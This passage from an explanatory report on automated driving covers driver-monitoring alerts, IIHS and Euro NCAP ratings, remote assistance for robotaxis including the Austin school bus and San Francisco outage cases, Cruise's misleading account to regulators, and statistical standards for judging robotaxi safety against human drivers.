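These results may mean that the reminders worked. Drivers responded faster and let fewer warnings escalate, and Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, called escalating reminders that use several senses "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". A driver who has just nudged the wheel is at least awake and has a hand on it. She may also have looked up, which breaks a long distraction into shorter, less dangerous ones.

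The other interpretation is that the drivers had learned the timing of the alerts. As the weeks went on, they more often looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel in the seconds around each alert. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. David Harkey, IIHS's president, said that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that.

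The second reading fits more of the results. If the reminders had made drivers more attentive, the car should have issued fewer of them, not 26% more. But nobody drove with the reminders switched off, so the study does not show that they made drivers worse off. The study also measured attention only during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the drive. And since many alerts went to people who were already holding the wheel, the volunteers were partly learning how to clear false alerts.

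A camera that tracks gaze would require more from drivers than a nudge of the steering wheel, but they can learn its timing too. A glance at the road lasting a fifth of a second was enough to meet the Mach-E's rule. Some drivers also try to deceive monitoring systems, so tests have to account for deliberate misuse as well as habit.

Carmakers could instead try to keep drivers involved in the driving. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whom the NTSB cites, found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the car. The car kept to the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers could feel this, which discouraged them from relying on it too much. But shared steering requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and Ford sells BlueCruise mainly on hands-free driving. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off, but neither Mach-E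 driver was doing so before the crash.

### Ratings, approval rules and the American gap

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), a car should respond to a driver who looks away or isn't ready to steer with at least two kinds of alert within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin to slow down, and it must be slowing down within 35 seconds. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

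Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The Mach-E was rated poor even though it met every requirement for attention reminders and came very close to meeting those for driver monitoring, because IIHS also scores other features, such as whether the automation works with emergency braking switched off. The time limits apply to a driver who stays disengaged, so a car can meet them with a timer that restarts every time the driver glances at the road.

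Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol, as the NTSB summarises it, covers both weaknesses that investigators found in Ford's system.

| | One long look away | Repeated short looks away | Phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, March 2024 | Alert within 10 s | Not listed | Hands-free systems should detect occupied hands |
| Euro NCAP, October 2025 | Alert after more than 3 s | 10 s in total within 30 s | Must detect it |
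| 2022 Mach-E in hands-free mode | Alert after 5 s | Not counted | Not detected in the line of sight |

Both programmes are voluntary, and a carmaker can sell a car that scores badly. By contrast, UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, is a condition of approval for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. It requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate the warnings if she is not. The European Union has also required a system that warns distracted drivers, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The EU rule covers manual driving as well as partial automation.

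The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together and asked NHTSA to make it compulsory. SAE International never responded. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that it had enough expertise to write a standard alone, and it presented some early research results that November. By March 2026 it had not proposed a rule.

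NHTSA has some reason not to rush a standard. If it had written one when several major carmakers relied on torque sensors alone, it might have fixed a poor measure in law for years. It would also help to know first whether any of these thresholds reduces crashes, since ratings of this kind test how a car responds on a track or a supervised drive. The NTSB argues that the European requirements show the technology is mature. That argument is persuasive only in showing that cars can count glances and detect phones. A standard could require those abilities now and leave the exact time thresholds open to revision.

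### Tesla after the recall

The most prominent American attempt to fix driver monitoring has been Tesla's December 2023 recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, made because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles or crashed at similar scenes, according to Digital Trends. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and allowed the car to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

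Nearly every car can receive such an update, but the update may not fix the problem. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own tests. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Tesla acknowledges in its owner's manual that the camera cannot monitor the driver in some conditions, such as poor lighting.

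Tesla's public statements can undermine the alerts. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although almost every American state bans texting while driving. A driver who believes him has more reason to dismiss an alert as a nuisance.

A newer investigation concerns how the car monitors itself. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It is examining whether the system detects when glare or something in the air, such as dust, has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver properly. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has said the data raise concerns about both abilities, but it has not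 yet reached a conclusion. Drivers may get no warning that the cameras are impaired, so they may need to be watching the road already to compensate.

On 13 October 2026, just before midnight, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It went past cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged.

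So far, the driver's statement is the main evidence that Full Self-Driving was on. He had just injured two police officers, so he had an obvious reason to mention the software, although admitting that he was asleep hardly helps him. Investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was on, though the car's data could settle this, and the police have not released the car's model or software version. If he is right, the car failed to stop for a brightly marked closure, and the monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or could not wake him in time. If the system was off, the crash is not evidence about driver monitoring in Full Self-Driving.

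### The camera in the cabin

Gaze monitoring points a camera at the driver's face whenever the automation is on, and some people will object to the camera however well the monitoring works. The images could reveal that the driver is ill, exhausted or crying. If the carmaker collects them, it might share them with an insurer or have to hand them to the police. Drivers can agree to this without knowing exactly what the company keeps, particularly if agreeing is the only way to use a feature they have already paid for.

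The objection has some merit in Ford's case. Drivers had to agree to share data with the company before first using BlueCruise, though owners could later withdraw consent and keep using it. One Ford programme collected records from a random selection of cars, showing alerts and whether the driver was looking at the road, with the date, time and speed. The monitoring module inside the car kept much less. It saved six seconds of gaze data and one photograph, and only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking while BlueCruise was on.

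Supporters of monitoring can reply that the car only needs to know briefly where the driver is looking, so it can analyse an image, discard it and send nothing to anyone. Other road users also have a stake, since the people in the stopped cars had no say in whether the driver behind them was paying attention. A driver who dislikes the camera can leave the automation off, but that doesn't avoid the European distraction warnings, which also apply when she drives by hand.

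If cars kept no images, investigators would lose useful evidence. In Philadelphia, the gaze data indicated that the driver was attentive, but the photograph showed that she might have been holding a phone. Without it, investigators would have had less reason to test how the system handled phones. A sensible rule might let cars save a few seconds of images around a crash, restrict who can view them, and require separate consent for anything sent to the company in ordinary use.

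The NTSB has repeated its recommendation that new vehicles detect alcohol impairment, with a camera or by other means, and prevent or limit driving when they find it. Such a system might have kept the driver in Philadelphia off the road. It would need to be much more accurate than a system that only sounds a chime, because a mistake could leave a sober person stranded.

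## Who oversees a car with nobody in the driving seat?

A robotaxi has no driver for a camera to monitor. When its software can't determine how to proceed, the car sends a question to a worker in a remote office, who most operators insist is not driving. The worker may be on another continent and answers without having seen the journey so far.

### Driving, advising and watching

| Role | What the person does | Who or what drives |
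|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes from a distance | The person |
| Remote assistant | Answers the system's questions or suggests a path | The system |
| Fleet monitor | Tracks the state of many cars and the workload of the staff | The system |
| On-board safety monitor | Rides in the car and can stop it | The system, until the monitor steps in |

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares its remote assistance to phoning a friend and says the software controls the car at all times. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) goes further, saying Aurora's driverless lorries are built so that nobody, whether employee or hacker, can steer or brake them remotely.

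Aurora was replying to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies in February 2026. Tesla told him that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo described a tool close to remote driving, which lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

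Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes how Waymo draws this distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. In favour of his view, a person whose answer determines whether a car stays or goes has made a driving decision, even if she never touches a wheel. On the other hand, a passenger who tells a taxi driver that the road ahead is closed is not driving the taxi. But the taxi driver can look for himself, whereas a robotaxi sends a question because its software could not answer it.

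### One question about a school bus

Suppose a Waymo car comes to roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern, and the software can't determine which lane they close. The car sends a request, which a dispatch system passes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a three-dimensional model of what the software has detected.

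She then answers the question. She can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the whole exchange takes seconds, and the software usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. Before following a proposed path, the software compares it with what the car's sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to ride in front of it.

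NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a remote agent answering a car's question incorrectly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

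Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the software's ability to reject advice did not help. It can refuse a path that runs into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. It had no such check on the answer "No", since uncertainty about the signals had prompted the question. When a situation is ambiguous, the person may in effect make the decision, even though the company describes her as an adviser.

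*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, also cites this case as a reason to doubt that the cars would ignore dangerous advice. It raises the questions of whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown her an outdated picture. Both are fair questions, but the NTSB's account gives no evidence for either explanation, and the agent was in Michigan rather than overseas.

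### Late, with a narrow view

Waymo says the typical one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could matter a great deal to a remote driver trying to avoid a pedestrian. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research that sets a limit for remote assistance. If a stationary car has sent a question about cones, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than the time the agent needs to understand the scene.

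That time is harder to reduce. The agent is in the same position as a Level 3 driver who looks up from her phone, except that the agent has never seen the street before. Rewinding the video helps, but watching it takes time. The question also directs her attention, so an agent who is asked which lane is closed may not look for the police officer waving traffic back.

A remote operator has more time to respond when the car is stationary than when it is moving, unless it is in someone's way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

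A more basic limit is that Waymo's agents don't watch the cars, so they can help only when the software detects a problem. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request. A Level 3 system can likewise fail to issue a takeover request, but the person in its driving seat might happen to notice the problem.

Waymo can reasonably defend this arrangement, because an agent who had to watch forty screens would probably miss even more than a supervising driver watching one road. Answering questions one at a time suits people better, but it means the software alone must prevent collisions. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

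### Seventeen people for a thousand cars

Because agents wait for requests instead of watching the cars, a small staff can support a large fleet. In an invented example, an operator has 1,000 cars, each car sends one request every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, about 17 agents would be busy at any time.

1,000 cars ÷ 2 hours = 500 requests per hour

500 requests × 2 minutes = 1,000 minutes of work per hour

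1,000 minutes ÷ 60 = 16.7 people busy on average

Seventeen people would still be too few, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a few extra people greatly reduce waiting.

| Staff on duty | Average wait before someone responds |
|---|---|
| 17 | 5.4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 seconds |
| 25 | Less than 1 second |

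A power cut that puts out the traffic lights in part of the city could overwhelm an operator with 25 people on duty, even though that number would normally seem comfortable. Suppose the power cut affects 400 of the cars, and each now needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. Together, the 25 people can answer 12.5 requests a minute, which is enough to keep about 62 of those cars moving. The other 338 are standing still, and each waits about 25 minutes for its turn, even if the staff ignore the rest of the fleet. Answering all 400 promptly would take well over 100 people.

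In the model, requests in ordinary times are assumed to be independent of each other. During a power cut they have a common cause, so the average from a quiet week is almost useless for estimating how many people the operator needs. Having the software settle more of these questions itself would be more effective than hiring. If it could settle nine in ten, about 15 people could handle the rest, but nobody would be checking the ones the software settled.

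### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm this. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo's product director later told the city that the cars had coped early on and that the requests built up during the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

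Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to company data cited in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals they crossed, though ordinary gridlock must have caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 times that someone had to retrieve a car manually.

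So far this looks like the worked example, but the staffing figures fit less well. Waymo says that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and that an exchange usually takes seconds. If each took ten seconds, 70 agents could answer 420 requests a minute, enough for every car in the Bay Area to send one every two minutes. Either requests took much longer to answer that night, or only some of the agents could answer them, or something else went wrong. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network also failed, which cut cars off from the office. Extra staff would not have helped with that. Outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed without the number of requests and the waiting times.

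Agents working through a simple queue also handle each car separately. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noted in a commentary for Stanford CIS that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting.

The city also had trouble reaching the company. Its dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., but at 8:30 p.m. the mayor was still asking whether the cars were off the road, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

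Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since someone at the company could have suspended the service as soon as the queue began to grow. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks its remote staff's workload and makes fewer taxis available when the staff are overloaded. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for disasters.

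Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blames regulators for requiring one. He thinks less human interference would make the cars safer. He may be right about dark traffic lights, and Waymo said after the power cut that it was revising its confirmation requests, which date from its early deployment. But the school bus's signals were working, and the software could not determine whether they were active.

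### What the companies disclosed about their staff

Before 2026, the public knew little about the people who answer these questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Only the American staff deal with collisions and the police.

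Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Markey's report objects that these staff hold Philippine driving licences, which don't prove that they know American traffic law. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules, tests them for each type of request and recertifies them every six months. A test on the actual task may well be better evidence than a licence. But Waymo treated as confidential its records of incidents in which remote advice played a part, so outsiders can't check how well the training works. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, confirmed in 2025 that the programme follows an industry guideline, but this doesn't show how often the staff give the right answers.

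Working conditions and training vary too. Aurora's assistants work twelve-hour shifts. At May Mobility, a shuttle company, shifts last less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. No federal standard covers any of this. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which is the most important number in the staffing example.

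Tesla has used more kinds of oversight than the others. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without this monitor. The monitor has much the same task as the test operator in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but has fewer controls within reach. Tesla's letter to Markey describes the Austin service as "fully autonomous" since its launch, a description that omits the monitors. Tesla also has remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto, who connect to a car only when internal software assigns them a request.

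### What Cruise did after the first impact

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded as usual by pulling over. The woman was trapped underneath, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

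Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the lane. Here it was dangerous, and the car did it before anyone in the remote assistance centre could intervene. Waymo told Markey that its cars are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. In Santa Monica, however, the car stopped in its lane and waited for directions. Pulling over automatically is safe only if the software can determine where the injured person is.

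The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and the California DMV. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff who met the officials meant to play the full video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the end, and nobody told them what it showed. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

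California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision, and its chief executive resigned. The company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, citing cost and competition.

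Engineers could correct the software within weeks. The second failure was more serious for oversight, because a regulator depends on the company for nearly everything it knows about a driverless car. The car has no driver who could give a separate account, and the company owns the video.

### The investigations of 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 cars the previous December because they might pass stopped school buses. It had already changed the software by then, but most of the incidents happened after the change. The Austin school district alone documented 19. NHTSA wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agent's wrong answer in January explains at most one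 of them. NHTSA has also been investigating the Santa Monica collision since January, and the NTSB is examining both that crash and the school bus incidents.

State and city officials have also put pressure on Waymo. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events after Waymo cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that on 17 November the California DMV ordered the company off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

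### Duties in California, Germany and the United Kingdom

California places the duties on the company that holds the permit. To test cars without a driver, the company must maintain a communication link between each car and a remote operator, monitor the car's status continuously, and train its remote staff. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company must pass on the instruction within two minutes. The law addresses some of the problems in the power cut, if the cars can still receive instructions and have somewhere to go. In December 2025 the DMV said it was also writing standards for remote drivers.

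German law requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to provide a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must then contact the passengers. The car must also refuse any instruction that would endanger someone. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. Germany regulates remote driving separately and has allowed it in approved areas since December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

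German law doesn't require the supervisor to watch every car continuously, so it allows the same division of labour that Waymo uses. It is stricter about who decides, because the supervisor formally approves the manoeuvre instead of only giving advice. That makes it clearer whose judgement counted, but it wouldn't have prevented the wrong answer in Austin.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for the driving. The operator, normally a company, has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. Later regulations are to settle the details, and the government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. A duty to detect problems could be broader than a duty to answer requests for help, because it could cover a car that makes a mistake without requesting help.

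## How safe must the system be before it is released?

Before an automated car carries passengers, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough for public roads. Automated cars will sometimes crash, so this decision needs a standard that allows some harm, and evidence that the car meets it.

### Four standards and a case that divides them

The least demanding common standard is that a system should do less harm than the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message, so some prefer to compare the system with a careful and competent driver. Others insist that no group of road users, such as cyclists, should be worse off than before. Another possible standard, from British health and safety law, is that the system be as safe as reasonably practicable. Its maker would then have to take every precaution unless its cost was grossly disproportionate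 to the risk it would remove.

These standards can give different answers about the same car. In a hypothetical city, traffic seriously injures 100 people a year. A company wants to release a robotaxi there, and its engineers know that an extra sensor would make the car better at detecting cyclists. The table shows how many people would be seriously injured each year if each kind of driver did all the driving in the city.

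| Seriously injured per year | Today's drivers | Careful, competent drivers only | The robotaxi | The robotaxi with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 35 | 40 | 38 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 62 | 51 |

Without the sensor, the robotaxi is much safer than the average driver, but it injures 12 more people than careful drivers would and four more cyclists than today's drivers do. Whether it is as safe as reasonably practicable depends on the price of the sensor. If the sensor costs a few hundred dollars per car, the company can't justify leaving it out. With the sensor, no group is worse off, but the car is still slightly less safe than a careful driver. The company could release it anyway under the "reasonably practicable" standard if no further improvement were affordable.

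In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say it is legitimate to compare a system either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. They add that having a lower crash rate than humans does not in itself make a system "safe". Comparing a system with a careful driver is much harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", to judge how its cars respond to particular conflicts, but says it can't derive a crash rate from the model.

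A regulator could also apply the careful-driver standard to individual incidents. A robotaxi with an excellent overall record might still drive past a school bus with its stop arms out, which a careful driver would not do.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, said in its 2017 report that the state should license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this "a positive balance of risks". If systems meet this condition, it said, the harm that engineers cannot prevent is no reason to keep them off the road.

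The German requirement seems to refer to human driving in general, so the robotaxi without the sensor would probably meet it. But the commission also put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, which gives the four additional cyclists some grounds for complaint. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the standards by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for automated cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall.

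### Does waiting cost lives?

If automated cars are already safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they improve further can lead to avoidable deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Waymo cites this finding to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

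Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, also says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

The argument for early release depends heavily on what happens after release. In another invented example, human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and robotaxis could take over 20% of the driving. Regulators can either release robotaxis now that are 10% safer than human drivers, or wait five years for ones that are 80% safer.

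| If regulators release the cars now | Lives saved compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| The cars reach 80% safer after five years, as they would have anyway | 100 |
| Experience on the road gets them to 80% after three years | 380 |
| The same, but a scandal after year five bans them for three years | −100 |

Most of the benefit of early release comes from faster learning, so much of it disappears if engineers can learn as much from supervised testing and simulation. The last row shows how a bad start could lead to more deaths than early release had prevented. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. But much of the damage at Cruise also came from its misleading account to regulators, so a cautious release would not have been enough unless the company was honest with them.

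Another objection is that cyclists and other road users, unlike a robotaxi's passengers, have not consented to the risk. They haven't consented to newly licensed teenage drivers either, so supporters of early release can argue that they have no more reason to complain about a machine, especially one that makes them safer. The comparison isn't perfect, since people accept the risk from new drivers partly because nearly everyone has been one or will need someone in the family to become one. A company that tests its product on a city's streets exposes residents to a risk they don't impose on it in return, and it keeps the profit.

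Asking every cyclist for permission would be impractical, and one refusal could keep everybody else in danger. An elected government can decide on residents' behalf, but it needs to know whether the cars increase anybody's risk. The objection that road users haven't consented is therefore most convincing when a company withholds its crash or mileage data, or when a particular group becomes less safe.

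Early harms may also fall on different people from those who benefit. The first deaths would occur in the cities where companies introduce their cars, while many of the lives saved would be elsewhere and years later. Even a much safer system will eventually kill someone whom a human driver would not have hit. A rule against any such death would forbid nearly every change to traffic, since even a new roundabout can kill someone who would otherwise have lived. It makes more sense to require that the system not be expected to raise the risk for any group.

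### What 275 million miles would show

Deaths are the harm that matters most, but they are too rare to be of much use in judging a new system. If a system causes deaths at a constant rate *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. In 2016, Kalra and Susan Paddock, also at RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

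The human rate has changed since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, and NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20. The required distance is 224 million miles at the 2022 rate and 250 million at the 2024 rate, so the conclusion hardly changes.

A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second to almost 580 million. Even a system half as deadly as human drivers would probably fail the test, because it would have a 78% chance of causing at least one death within 275 million miles.

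Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, which it doesn't report separately, although the 271.3 million miles it had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 look close to the target. The national death rate is also the wrong comparison for a service that has driven mostly on city streets. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the motorways. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the local human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

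Researchers therefore compare rates of less severe crashes. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, roughly 300 times the national death rate, so a difference in safety shows up much sooner. But fewer injuries need not mean proportionally fewer deaths. A car could be very good at avoiding minor collisions at junctions and still have a rare fault that makes it hit a stationary lorry at full speed.

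These statistics also cannot inform the first release decision, because a company can collect driverless miles only after release. Waymo decides beforehand whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that no unreasonable risk remains. It later checks that argument against the crash record, but says its crash comparisons are not meant to establish that the cars are safe enough. Some of its earlier evidence came from simulating its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

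### Waymo's record against human drivers

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-recorded crashes by human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). Waymo's own researchers, who had an interest in the result, conducted the study. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

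Waymo has since applied the same methods to more miles, through June 2026. This update is the company's own count, and no journal has reviewed it separately. The crash numbers in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome, 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
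| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

With only three serious crashes, the first result could range from roughly 85% to 99% through chance alone. This range is much narrower than the one in the published paper, but it doesn't account for errors in the benchmark.

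The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of them to the police, which increases the number expected from human drivers. Without this adjustment, the expected number would be about 696, and Waymo's 183 crashes would still be 74% lower.

Teoh and colleagues checked the company's claims with a different method. Operators have had to tell NHTSA about scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They narrowed 1,692 records to 736 relevant crashes and judged that 159 of them (22%) would or might have led to a call. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

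Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study is a preprint, and the researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, but they assessed the crashes themselves and reached much the same result as the company.

There was less evidence about cyclists. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. The evidence in 2024 therefore did not prove that cyclists were no worse off, even though the overall result was already convincing. Waymo's later figures for cyclists are much better, though they count only injury crashes.

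The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that police records may explain the difference. More than half of the recorded crashes by human drivers in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco police probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's rate for all crashes was slightly higher than the human rate, but this was based on two Waymo crashes.

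### What the Waymo comparison leaves out

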